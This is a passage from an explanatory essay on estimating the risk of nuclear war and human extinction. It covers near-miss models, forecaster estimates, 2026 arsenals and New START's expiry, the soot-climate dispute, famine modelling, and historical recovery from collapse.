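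Confusing nuclear use with nuclear catastrophe can badly distort an estimate of extinction. The tournament's nuclear experts implied that about 7 percent of nuclear global catastrophes would kill everyone. Someone who multiplied that by the 47 percent chance of any nuclear use would get a 3.3 percent chance of nuclear extinction by 2100, six times the experts' own median.

Even "any use" is hard to define. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, 36 specialists and forecasters considered hypothetical crises between the United States and Russia, China or North Korea. The study counted any detonation outside a state's own territory as use, including a test in a remote place, on the grounds that tests, demonstrations and attacks can't be clearly separated. By that definition, Britain's nuclear tests in Australia in the 1950s would count as use and break the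 81-year record of non-use.

### Learning from wars that nearly happened

One nuclear war provides little data, so some analysts also study near misses. Hellman explains the idea with Concorde, the supersonic airliner, which had no fatal accidents before its crash in July 2000. A burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire and the plane went down. Concorde's tyres had already been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tyres, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Someone who had studied these tyre failures and punctured tanks could have seen before the crash that the plane was dangerous.

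In 2008 Hellman applied the same method to a crisis like the one over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Baum and colleagues set out his model as a product of four numbers:

**Yearly rate of full-scale war = rate of initiating events × chance of a crisis × chance of nuclear use × chance that use becomes full-scale war**

He took the first two numbers from the historical record: 0.06 events a year and a one-third chance that such an event becomes a crisis. Together they imply a crisis about every 50 years. The last two steps had no historical record, so he used a range of 10 to 50 percent for each. The result is 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, and this 25-fold range comes entirely from the last two steps.

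His later figure of 1 percent comes from a rougher calculation. He thinks a risk of 10 percent a year is too high, because the world would have had only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving the 66 years of mutual deterrence he counts from 1955. He also thinks 0.1 percent is too low. At that rate the world could expect to last about a thousand years, but that period would include roughly 15 crises like the Cuban one, and he doubts that all of them would end peacefully. He settles on the order of magnitude in between, with a range from a third of a percent to 3 percent.

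The argument against 0.1 percent depends on how dangerous the Cuban crisis was, and the people who managed it disagreed. President John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at 1 in 100. Fifteen such crises would almost certainly include at least one war at Kennedy's lower figure, but the chance would be only 14 percent at Bundy's. If one such crisis happens every 66 years, the yearly risk is about 0.5 percent using Kennedy's lower figure and 0.015 percent using Bundy's. Part of the gap may exist because Kennedy was estimating the chance of any war, including a conventional one, while Bundy was estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange.

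Neither Kennedy nor Bundy knew all the important facts. American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges on Soviet submarines without knowing that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. The Soviet Union also had battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba, which most of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted to invade. After this became known in 1992, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said that the invaders would almost surely have met nuclear fire. These discoveries are a good reason to think Bundy's estimate was too low, but they do not show that Kennedy's was right.

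False alarms can also start a war, because a government that wrongly believes it is under attack may launch what it thinks is a counterattack. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a warning that American missiles were on their way and decided not to pass it up the chain of command. Tegmark (2015), in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, notes that a computer would have followed protocol.

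*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models the path from an alarm to a launch as a series of meetings in the American chain of command. An alarm leads to a first conference of officers, which may call a second to assess the threat. The second may call a third, which briefs the president. The yearly risk is the yearly rate of alarms multiplied by the chance of passing each stage and the chance that the last one ends in a launch. The early stages have happened often enough to study, but nobody has observed the final decision about whether to launch.

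Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) shows how much the estimated risk of war depends on the chance that a false alarm leads to one. It counts two serious false alarms in 50 years, Petrov's and a 1995 incident in which Russia mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a missile, and so puts the rate of such incidents at 4 percent a year. The yearly risk of war would be 0.4 percent if one in ten of them led to war, and 0.004 percent if one in a thousand did.

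### Do near misses show danger or safety?

Analysts disagree on how many near misses there have been. Bennett's chapter on case studies of nuclear risk lists 12 cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered it or might have done so, and 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, including the Second World War.

A longer list of incidents does not by itself mean a higher risk. If 59 incidents passed without nuclear war, then by the rule of three their average chance of causing one was probably below 3/59, or about 5 percent. Multiplying that by 59 incidents in 72 years, the period the dataset covers, gives an upper bound of 4.2 percent a year. Applying the rule directly to 72 years without nuclear war gives the same bound, 3/72, so the list adds information only if someone judges how close each incident came to war.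 Baum and colleagues decline to do this because historians disagree so much.

Some of the judgments are very rough because they rest on the views of only two people. According to crew accounts of the most famous submarine incident, the captain ordered a nuclear torpedo made ready and another officer talked him out of it. Hellman suggests a 25 percent chance that the crew would have fired, because one of the two officers wanted to. Baum and colleagues report that, in other accounts, the submarine was never close to launching anything. Hellman reasons similarly about 1999, when a British general in Kosovo refused an American superior's order that might have led to fighting with Russian troops. He assigns a 50 percent chance that the British general would have agreed, because one of the two generals favoured the action.

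Secrecy probably makes the list of known near misses too short. Americans learned about the nuclear torpedoes only forty years after the crisis, and tournament participants pointed out that other near misses may still be classified. But secrecy could also hide routine checks that would have stopped a false alarm at the next stage, so correcting for it might not raise the estimate.

Analysts disagree more deeply about what near misses show. Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that individuals have prevented nuclear use on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. On this view, the safeguards failed and the world was lucky that those people were on duty. According to Baum and colleagues, the analyst Bruno Tertrais takes the opposite view, that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. One argument for this view is that a person who can disbelieve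 an alarm may be part of the safety system, even if official procedure doesn't mention it. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how many other officers would have acted as Petrov did, and nobody has good data on that.

Survivorship bias is a subtler problem. Baum and colleagues point out that if a nuclear war had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to study the record. Anyone who does study it will therefore find no such war, however high the risk was. This is a strong objection to using the record to estimate the probability of a war that kills everyone, but a much weaker one for wars that leave survivors. If a war killed a tenth of humanity, the other nine-tenths could still record it. Someone who expects most people to survive a nuclear war should make only a small correction for survivorship.

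### Weapons, treaties and conflicts in 2026

Any average over 81 years includes years that were much safer or more dangerous than the present. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis accounted for more than 10 percent of all the risk since 1955. A forecaster in 2026 has to decide whether the present is safer or more dangerous than average.

The nine nuclear-armed states had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the yearly assessment from a Stockholm peace research institute. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and the rest were retired. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were on missiles or at bases with aircraft, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on high alert. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the usable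 stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year. SIPRI's (2026) country estimates show which states' stockpiles grew.

| Country | Usable warheads, January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| China | 600 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 |
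| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 |

An increase of little more than 1 percent, in approximate figures, is almost no evidence of whether a war will start. Alert levels matter more. Baum and colleagues explain that keeping missiles ready to launch may deter a deliberate attack but also makes a mistaken launch more likely. Whether it raises the total risk depends on which effect is larger.

New START, signed in 2010, limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over half a century (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year, but President Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, and China refused to take part.

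Part of the loss came before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), stopped the required exchanges of data, although both sides said they still respected the limits. On the day the treaty expired, the two countries agreed to restore high-level contact between their armed forces, which could help prevent a misunderstanding. But in August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries had gone six months without arms control.

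Nuclear-armed states are also fighting wars. In its continuing war in Ukraine, Russia has fired missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, most recently in May 2026 with conventional ones. During a short conflict in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles. SIPRI says both sides then took steps to avoid escalation, so the episode can support either view of near misses.

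On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable for it and announced no arms-control talks. The declaration did not mention Ukraine or the American conflict with Iran.

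Most of these conditions look worse than those of the early 2020s, but there is no accepted way to convert them into a probability.

### How forecasts have moved since 2022

Few forecasters have published repeated answers to exactly the same question, so it is hard to trace how their estimates have changed. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, 13 experienced forecasters recruited by Metaculus gave a median probability of 0.35 percent for a full-scale nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States before the end of the year. They thought this was close to the average risk during the Cold War.

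Fears peaked that autumn. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie study quotes, American intelligence agencies estimated a 50 percent chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled his troops in Kherson. In October, Samotsvety (2022) put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month at 5.3 percent. If that monthly risk had lasted a year, the chance of use would have been almost 50 percent. Later in October, the group added a note saying that its estimates already seemed out of date.

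Ord thought by 2024 that the risk had risen, while that year's superforecasters seemed less worried than a different group had been in 2022. On the Metaculus question *Conditional on New START not being renewed or replaced*, 24 forecasters gave a median probability of 3.9 percent for a nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States by 2035. That is about 0.4 percent a year over the roughly nine years after the treaty's expiry, which is close to the 2022 estimate even though the question assumed the treaty would lapse. The mean was 13.2 percent, so a few forecasters must have given much higher probabilities.

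Individual forecasters can differ much more than these medians do. The Carnegie study cites eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear strike on London within a month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

### From the first explosion to a large war

Evidence about how wars start does not show how large they become. The United States dropped the only two nuclear bombs ever used in war on Japan in 1945. Japan had no nuclear weapons, so no nuclear-armed state has ever had to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack.

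Estimates of escalation vary accordingly. Samotsvety estimated that if Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, there was a 2.5 percent chance of nuclear conflict spreading beyond Ukraine within the next month. Hellman's 2008 model gave a 10 to 50 percent chance that the first use in a superpower crisis would lead to full-scale war. A direct confrontation between superpowers is presumably more dangerous, but there are no past cases on which to base either estimate. Participants in the Carnegie workshops generally thought that a conflict would most probably cross the nuclear threshold with a test or demonstration. If so, the event that ended the 81-year record might kill nobody. The participants also generally thought that the United States would be unlikely to respond to a test or demonstration with a nuclear detonation of its own.

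"Full-scale" covers a wide range too. Metaculus' definition required at least 200 launched warheads, about 2 percent of the world's usable stockpile. A war that used every deployed warhead would involve twenty times as many. The number of survivors would depend on how many warheads hit cities, how much soot the fires sent into the upper atmosphere and how well crops grew afterwards. Counts of false alarms and of years without nuclear war provide no evidence about any of these.

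## Climate and food models: who would survive a nuclear war

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues modelled a nuclear war in which explosions kill 360 million people and hunger kills more than 5 billion. Most of those who starve live in countries that no warhead hits. More than a billion people survive, so even this war falls far short of extinction.

Nuclear war leads to hunger through a long chain of events. Warheads set cities on fire, and some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, where it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years. The land cools, harvests fail, and countries stop selling food to one another. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the evidence for each step. The review, requested by the US Congress, includes no new modelling and leaves out radioactive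 fallout. It concludes that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but understand much less about which targets countries would choose, how modern cities burn and how societies would react.

### How many warheads would hit cities

In Xia's largest war, 4,400 warheads hit cities in seven countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each warhead has a yield of 100 kilotons, nearly seven times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The world has fewer than 4,400 warheads deployed, so the attackers would have to take some out of storage during the war. The National Academies suggest modelling a large war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, assuming that a government would keep about half its stockpile in reserve. Their smaller scenarios use 400 warheads, 150 and one.

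The number of cities hit matters more than the total number of warheads, because a missile silo surrounded by fields has little near it that can burn. Forecasts of this number are very uncertain. In early 2024, the combined forecast on Metaculus gave even odds that between 3.7 and 63 percent of detonations in a nuclear war would be aimed at population or industry. If 2,000 warheads detonated, that would be between 74 and 1,260 of them.

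### How much soot would rise above the rain

Researchers disagree most sharply about a much smaller war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. Alan Robock and colleagues introduced this scenario in 2007, in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. They found that sunlight would heat the dark smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere, where little removes it.

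Modellers usually estimate the soot by multiplying several quantities:

**Soot in the upper air = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that burns × soot per tonne of fuel × share that escapes the rain**

Few of these quantities are well known for any modern city. In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills and colleagues assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that rain would remove 20 percent of the soot. They started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot between about 9 and 13.5 kilometres up. Most of it reached the stratosphere within weeks, and the amount there took 8.7 years to fall to 37 percent of its starting level. In the model, the average surface temperature fell to its lowest in a thousand years, and populated areas lost 20 to 50 percent of the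 ozone that protects people and crops from ultraviolet light.

A team led by Jon Reisner at Los Alamos National Laboratory reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. They simulated the fireball and the fire to find how high the soot would rise, instead of assuming a height. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* reports about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, only a quarter less than Mills and colleagues used, but the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, so rain could wash it out. Temperatures changed noticeably for five years at most, and no simulation produced a nuclear winter.

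Reisner's team also ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot in the upper air and got results similar to those of earlier studies. So the two groups disagree mainly about how cities burn, and hardly at all about how the climate responds to soot.

*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess 2020) describes the argument that followed. Robock and two colleagues objected that the fire in Reisner's model was far too weak. A firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single column of rising air, needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre of ground. Reisner's team had used data from a suburb of Atlanta, partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. By Robock's calculation, the area around the explosion contained only 0.14 grams per square centimetre. Estimates for the fifty leading targets in India and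 Pakistan range from 12.6 to 94.5 grams.

The critics also objected that the simulated fire lasted 40 minutes, whereas those in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Tokyo burned for hours, and that the simulation left out the storm clouds that large fires create. Such clouds carried smoke from Canadian wildfires into the stratosphere in 2017.

Reisner's team reran its fire simulation with more fuel. Raising the load from 1 gram to 4 roughly doubled the soot, but raising it to 72 grams produced only about six times as much as the original fire, because the flames ran short of oxygen. The team had also assumed that all the fuel turned into soot, which it now said exaggerated the amount by a factor of 10 to 100. With both corrections, the original 3.7 million tonnes would fall to between 0.2 and 2 million, even with plenty of fuel.

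*Reply to Comment by Robock et al* accepts that the simulation it defends did not produce a firestorm. It argues that one is unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete, because the blast would knock many of them down and the rubble would smother the flames. It agrees that the effect of storm clouds needs more research. According to Hess, the same researchers argue that the clouds might remove more soot in rain than they lift.

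This addresses the complaint about fuel better than the complaint about firestorms. According to Hess, Reisner's later simulations also produced no firestorm over Los Angeles or Chicago with a 100-kiloton bomb. That could mean modern cities do not burn as Hiroshima did, or that the model cannot produce a firestorm anywhere. Testing whether the model can reproduce the Hiroshima fire would help to show which explanation is right.

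A third group simulated individual smoke plumes with a weather model and fed the soot into a separate climate model. Their paper, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, found an intermediate result, with effects lasting about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

The National Academies have not settled the dispute, and Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, still describes scientists as divided. Their committee found that nobody has good maps of how much fuel modern cities contain. Researchers also don't know how well rubble burns or how much soot rain would remove. A blast wave can put out flames, but the damage it does can also start new fires.

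The Los Alamos results are for a hundred small bombs, and it isn't clear how far they apply to a war between the United States and Russia. Reisner himself estimated that significant climate effects would require attacks on at least 50 to 100 cities in a region, and a large war could easily involve that many. Xia's largest war puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. If the fires put up only a tenth as much, the total would still be close to her 16-million-tonne scenario, in which more than 900 million people run out of food. A hundredth as much would be less than a third of the soot in her smallest scenario. Depending on how much soot burning cities send into the stratosphere, a large war could therefore cause a global famine or kill mostly people in the countries that fight it.

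### How much food would be left

Xia and her colleagues put six amounts of soot into a climate model, then used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight in models of crops and fisheries. The first five scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads | Yield of each (kilotons) | Deaths from explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
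| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures are based on the world in 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion people. In the smallest war, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C, and crops provide 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years, a larger fall than any since records began in 1961. In the largest war, farmland cools by up to 14.8°C, and crop calories fall by about 90 percent after three or four years. During the last ice age, the whole planet was about 5°C colder than now.

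Estimating deaths from the size of a harvest takes several more assumptions. Xia's team assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year, that half the grain normally fed to livestock goes to people, and that international trade in food stops. In the model, each country then gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to keep them alive, and gives everyone else nothing.

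The halt in trade greatly increases the number of people who starve. If trade had stopped in 2010 without any war, about 350 million people, or 5 percent of the population, could not have survived on their own country's food. That is more than the 255 million who starve in the smallest war, where people eat some of the grain normally fed to animals. With 16 million tonnes of soot, the calories available worldwide fall by only about 6 percent. That would still be enough for everyone if countries shared their food, but 926 million people starve because the food is in other countries.

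Even after the largest India–Pakistan war modelled, which produces 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could feed everyone if countries shared all their food equally, wasted none at home and gave all the edible livestock feed to people. The same failed harvests could therefore lead to 2.5 billion deaths from hunger or to almost none, depending on how countries use the remaining food.

In the largest war, by contrast, everybody would starve if the whole world shared its food equally. The calories available worldwide fall by about 77 percent, so each person would get at most about 650 kilocalories a day, a third of what Xia's team considered necessary. More than a billion people survive in the model because some countries have much more food than others and because each country feeds some people fully. In practice, governments would find it very hard to feed a chosen minority while the majority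 starved, and fighting over food could kill many people whom the model counts as survivors.

Whether trade would stop would depend on politics. The United States and Russia, both major food exporters, would lose most of their harvest in the larger wars and have little left to sell. The National Academies expect hoarding, mass displacement and failures that spread through supply chains and financial systems, but say global connections could also help countries recover. In an exchange about these models, one commenter suggested that governments would be less likely to ban exports if they knew they could produce food without much sunlight. The outcome might then be either continued trade and plenty of emergency food, or neither trade nor emergency food, perhaps with the loss of industrial civilisation. Vasco Grilo, whose estimate of extinction risk had started the exchange, expected something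 in between, because some countries would be better prepared than others and export bans could be partial.

Xia's team left out several responses that could save lives. Farmers could switch to hardier crops or plough up pasture, which covers about twice as much land as crops do. Governments could ration stored food to make it last beyond the first year. But the team also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, damage from ultraviolet light and the loss of pollinating insects. Their crop model does not include killing frosts either. Hess reports that Mills and colleagues expected such frosts to shorten the growing season by up to 40 days after a war that produced only 5 million tonnes of soot. It is hard to tell whether the omissions make the death tolls too high or too low.

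### Where people would still have food

Subtracting 5.3 billion from 6.7 billion leaves about 1.4 billion people alive after the largest war, or about 1 billion if the 5.3 billion includes none of the 360 million people killed by explosions. One billion is 200,000 times the tournament's threshold for extinction. Even if the model overstated the number of survivors a thousandfold, a million people would remain.

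Survival would vary by country. In the largest war modelled, China, Russia and the United States lose about 99 percent of their food calories. India, which is not a target in that war, loses about 65 percent. The remaining third could in theory keep several hundred million people alive, but only if the country avoided the chaos that such a shortage would probably cause.

Australia would do much better. Without trade, Australians would get almost half their calories from wheat, and in the model their wheat harvests fall only slightly or even improve, because cooler weather suits the crop there. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries. Both are islands in the Southern Hemisphere, surrounded by ocean that loses heat much more slowly than land. They are also far from the likely fighting, since all four of the National Academies' war scenarios take place in the Northern Hemisphere. Australia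 and New Zealand together have more than 30 million people, so humanity could survive even if farming failed completely everywhere else.

The Australian result depends heavily on how one crop model treats wheat, and Xia's team ran only one climate simulation for each of the larger wars. Australia is also an American ally and might be attacked. Xia's team expects refugees to arrive from Asia and elsewhere, and farms would lack many imported supplies. These problems could kill a large share of the population, but it would take something much worse to kill all but a few thousand people across two countries of that size.

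The sea would provide a little food almost everywhere. In the largest war, the growth of plankton, the base of the ocean food web, falls by 37 percent, far less than crop production. Wild sea fish supply only about 0.5 percent of the world's calories, so they could not prevent a famine. But in a world of 6.7 billion people, that is enough to feed about 33 million. If the catch halved, it could still feed about 17 million, provided crews had fuel and could keep the fish for themselves.

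Some foods need little or no sunlight. Mushrooms can grow in the dark, and factories can make protein by feeding methane or hydrogen to microbes, or sugar from plant cellulose. Seaweed is another candidate. Xia's team thinks such foods could save many lives if the farms and factories were already running, but doubts that people could build enough of them by the second year, when stored food would have run out. Production would not need to be large for the species to survive, because a few working factories with a supply of raw material could feed more people than the extinction threshold requires.

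The cold might last longer than the soot. The National Academies mention the possibility that spreading snow and ice would reflect enough sunlight to bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions. That would be terrible for farming and could greatly delay recovery. However, people lived through the last ice age with stone tools and no farms.

### Could the risk of extinction be one in billions?

These arguments make it unlikely that a nuclear war would kill everyone, but they don't give a number. In 2024 Grilo, who was arguing that donors worried about extinction should give priority to AI over nuclear war, tried to calculate one. He multiplied three probabilities:

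- Somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year: 1.31 percent
- The war leaves the world with too little food, even if people share it: 4.22 percent
- Everyone then dies: 1 in a million

The product is about 1 in 1.8 billion per year. The second factor is low because forecasters thought most nuclear wars would be small, and put the chance of more than 1,000 detonations at only 11 percent. Grilo interprets Xia's results to mean that the world would run short of food in this sense only if more than about 84 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. To estimate the soot, he combined two figures for soot per kiloton that differ by a factor of 68.

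He then combined his answer with a second estimate of about 1 in 16 trillion, based on deaths in past wars. He took the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) and got about 1 in 170 billion per year. An ordinary average would have given 1 in 3.6 billion, 47 times higher. The evidence about nuclear war doesn't determine which average to use.

The third factor matters even more. Grilo chose 1 in a million because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. A commenter objected that this is the risk for a species under ordinary conditions, not for one that is starving. By the same reasoning, humans, as mammals, would have a 1 in a million chance of dying out in a normal year, so a nuclear winter would add no danger. Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than a random mammal species and that a severe food shortage would raise their risk to that level.

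Grilo's first two factors together imply a catastrophic food shortage about once in 1,800 years. The tournament superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction by 2100 at 0.074 percent, or roughly 1 in 100,000 per year. They could accept both factors and still reach their figure if they thought nearly 2 percent of such shortages would kill everyone. Most of the gap between them and Grilo could therefore come from the probability that such a shortage causes extinction, which he puts at 1 in a million and which no climate or crop model calculates.

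Other critics argued that an estimate this low cannot allow enough for the chance that the model is wrong. The overall risk is an average over both possibilities:

**Risk = chance the model is right × risk if it is right + chance it is wrong × risk if it is wrong**

One critic supposed a 10 percent chance that the true risk is above 0.001 percent. The overall risk must then be at least 0.0001 percent, or 1 in a million, however small it is in the other 90 percent of cases. If these are yearly figures, that is about 170,000 times Grilo's estimate. The critic compared Grilo's calculation to the models banks used for mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis, which made mass defaults look practically impossible. The defaults happened because the models were wrong, and adjusting their output a little would not have helped.

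Grilo answered that uncertainty can mean a risk is lower than it seems as well as higher, and that his estimate of 1 in a million already allowed for unknown dangers. He said that for the superforecasters to be right, his model would have to miss 99.9998 percent of the risk. His critic did not find that surprising. If a program meant to print random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, it almost certainly has a bug, because the chance of a working program doing so is negligible.

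The estimate from past wars has a similar weakness. Grilo fitted curves to the worst years for war deaths between 1400 and 2000, and some of the curves gave extinction a probability close to zero. Another commenter, Linch, pointed out that curves which fit a few dozen data points equally well can give vastly different probabilities for events far outside the data. None of those years had a war between countries with thousands of nuclear weapons.

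The critics are more convincing. Nobody knows enough about cities, crops and desperate people to justify a figure of 1 in 170 billion. But their objection doesn't show that the risk is large. A yearly risk of 1 in a million, the minimum in the critic's example, would add up to about 0.007 percent by 2100, a tenth of the superforecasters' median. Defending a nuclear extinction risk of several percent would require explaining how the people in Australia, New Zealand and thousands of smaller refuges would die, and neither side in the exchange described such a scenario.

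### Damage that outlasts the famine

In the same exchange, Carl Shulman agreed with Grilo that people should not treat nuclear war mainly as a direct extinction risk. He thought even Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 over a century was too high. But he argued that most of the existential risk comes from what a war would do to the civilisation that survived it, which Grilo had left out.

One of his concerns was that an all-out war could lead a government to release a secret arsenal of biological weapons, just when other countries were least able to defend themselves. Unlike soot or hunger, an engineered disease could reach people in places with plenty of food. Grilo asked what evidence there was that a nuclear war would make such a release much more likely.

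Shulman also worried that a war might end international cooperation and destroy democratic institutions that owe a good deal to luck. It could wreck Russia and the NATO countries and leave China's government dominant just as somebody develops very powerful AI. That government might then be able to make its rule permanent. This argument doesn't depend on a severe nuclear winter, so it would still hold if the Los Alamos team were right about soot.

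Grilo accepted that these effects might matter but said that hardly anyone had studied how likely they were. He would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to permanent AI-backed rule this century were below 1 in 100 million. Shulman did not consider such an outcome remote. Neither offered a model. This disagreement is much harder to narrow than the one about soot, where experiments on burning building materials could at least provide some evidence.

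Shulman thinks near-term extinction makes up a far larger share of the existential risk from AI than of that from nuclear war. If he is right, comparing only extinction risks makes nuclear war look less important than it is. The lasting harm from a nuclear war would depend largely on what the survivors could rebuild after the first decade.

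## Recovery after collapse: past disasters and scenario studies

"Humanity would recover" can mean that some people would survive, that the population would grow again, or that the survivors' descendants would rebuild an industrial civilisation. A forecast of extinction depends only on whether anyone survives, while Parfit's comparison of nuclear wars and any estimate of existential catastrophe also depend on whether the survivors' descendants rebuild. Survival does not guarantee rebuilding, because humans lived for roughly 200,000 years without industry and could do so again.

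### Plagues, conquests and fallen empires

The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century, according to a script by the video channel A Happier World. The script puts the toll at about a tenth of the world's population, while Astral Codex Ten puts it at about a fifth. Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but the plague did little to hold back technology or the economy. It left fields, tools and buildings intact, and most survivors already knew how to farm.

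If Europe lost half its people and replaced them in 200 years, it recovered fairly quickly, with its population growing by about 0.35 percent a year. At that rate, a world that had lost 99 percent of its people would need about 1,300 years to return to 8 billion. Industry might recover sooner, since the Industrial Revolution was already under way in 1800, when the world had only about a billion people.

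Hiroshima recovered much faster. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 percent of the buildings, but within days a bank had reopened, the water pumps were working and some trains were running. The population returned to its earlier level within a decade. A city can recover that quickly because people and supplies arrive from undamaged places. After a global collapse, there might be no such places, or none with anything to spare.

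The depopulation of the Americas is closer in scale to a severe nuclear winter. Koch and colleagues, cited in Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species*, estimate that diseases brought by European colonists in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries killed 90 percent of the indigenous population. Indigenous peoples survived, so a population can lose nine-tenths of its members without dying out. But they had little chance to rebuild their states, because the colonists took over much of their land. The later history of the Americas is therefore a poor guide to what survivors of a global collapse would build, since such survivors would have no outsiders to conquer or help them.

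Regional collapses are common. Between 1200 and 1150 BC, Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite empire fell, and Egypt and Assyria were much weaker afterwards. The city of Rome once had a million people, but its population fell in the fifth century and did not pass its old peak until the 1930s. Rome's regrowth is a poor measure of how long civilisation took to recover, because London had a million people over a century before Rome did again.

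Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk, argues in his book *Goliath's Curse* that civilisations usually fall over decades or centuries. Grist quotes his remark that to a peasant in Spain, the fall of Rome "may have barely been perceptible". The peasant could carry on partly because he grew his own food, which most people in rich countries today do not do. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a breakdown in power and food supplies would quickly make cities uninhabitable.

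For earlier periods, archaeologists can estimate changes in population from the amount of radiocarbon-dated material that people left behind. In a blog post on recovery times, Jehn (2024) describes a study by Riris and colleagues that combined 16 such datasets covering the past 30,000 years. Every region had repeated declines. Most recoveries took 100 to 500 years, and the longest took 2,000. Populations that had declined more often recovered faster, so Jehn suspects that modern civilisation, which has had little experience of decline, might recover slowly. The data measure only population size, so they support the claim that populations grow back but provide no evidence about rebuilding infrastructure such as power grids.

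### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

The longest record of survival is that of the species itself. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to work out how high the risk from natural causes could be. If that risk is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving t years is:

**P(survival for t years) = exp(−μt)**

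If the yearly risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider higher rates almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10 percent, so rates between the two are unlikely but possible. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* about 2 million years ago lowers the 10 percent bound to 1 in 870,000. The method doesn't require a list of hazards, because humanity's survival record covers asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural dangers that nobody has identified.

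One objection is survivorship bias, since only a species that survived could do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long humans might take to become capable of studying their own past. If extinction rates were very high, the few lineages that survived to reach that point would usually have reached it early, so a history as long as humanity's would be unusual. In the simplest model, correcting for the bias changed the bounds by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if humans could not have developed science much earlier than they did, for example because it always takes almost exactly 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible.

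The bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or other human-made dangers. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2022) argues that it provides little reassurance even about natural ones. The same eruption could do very different damage to scattered foragers and to a world that depends on trade and electricity. The record also covers only extinction, not the collapse of a civilisation.

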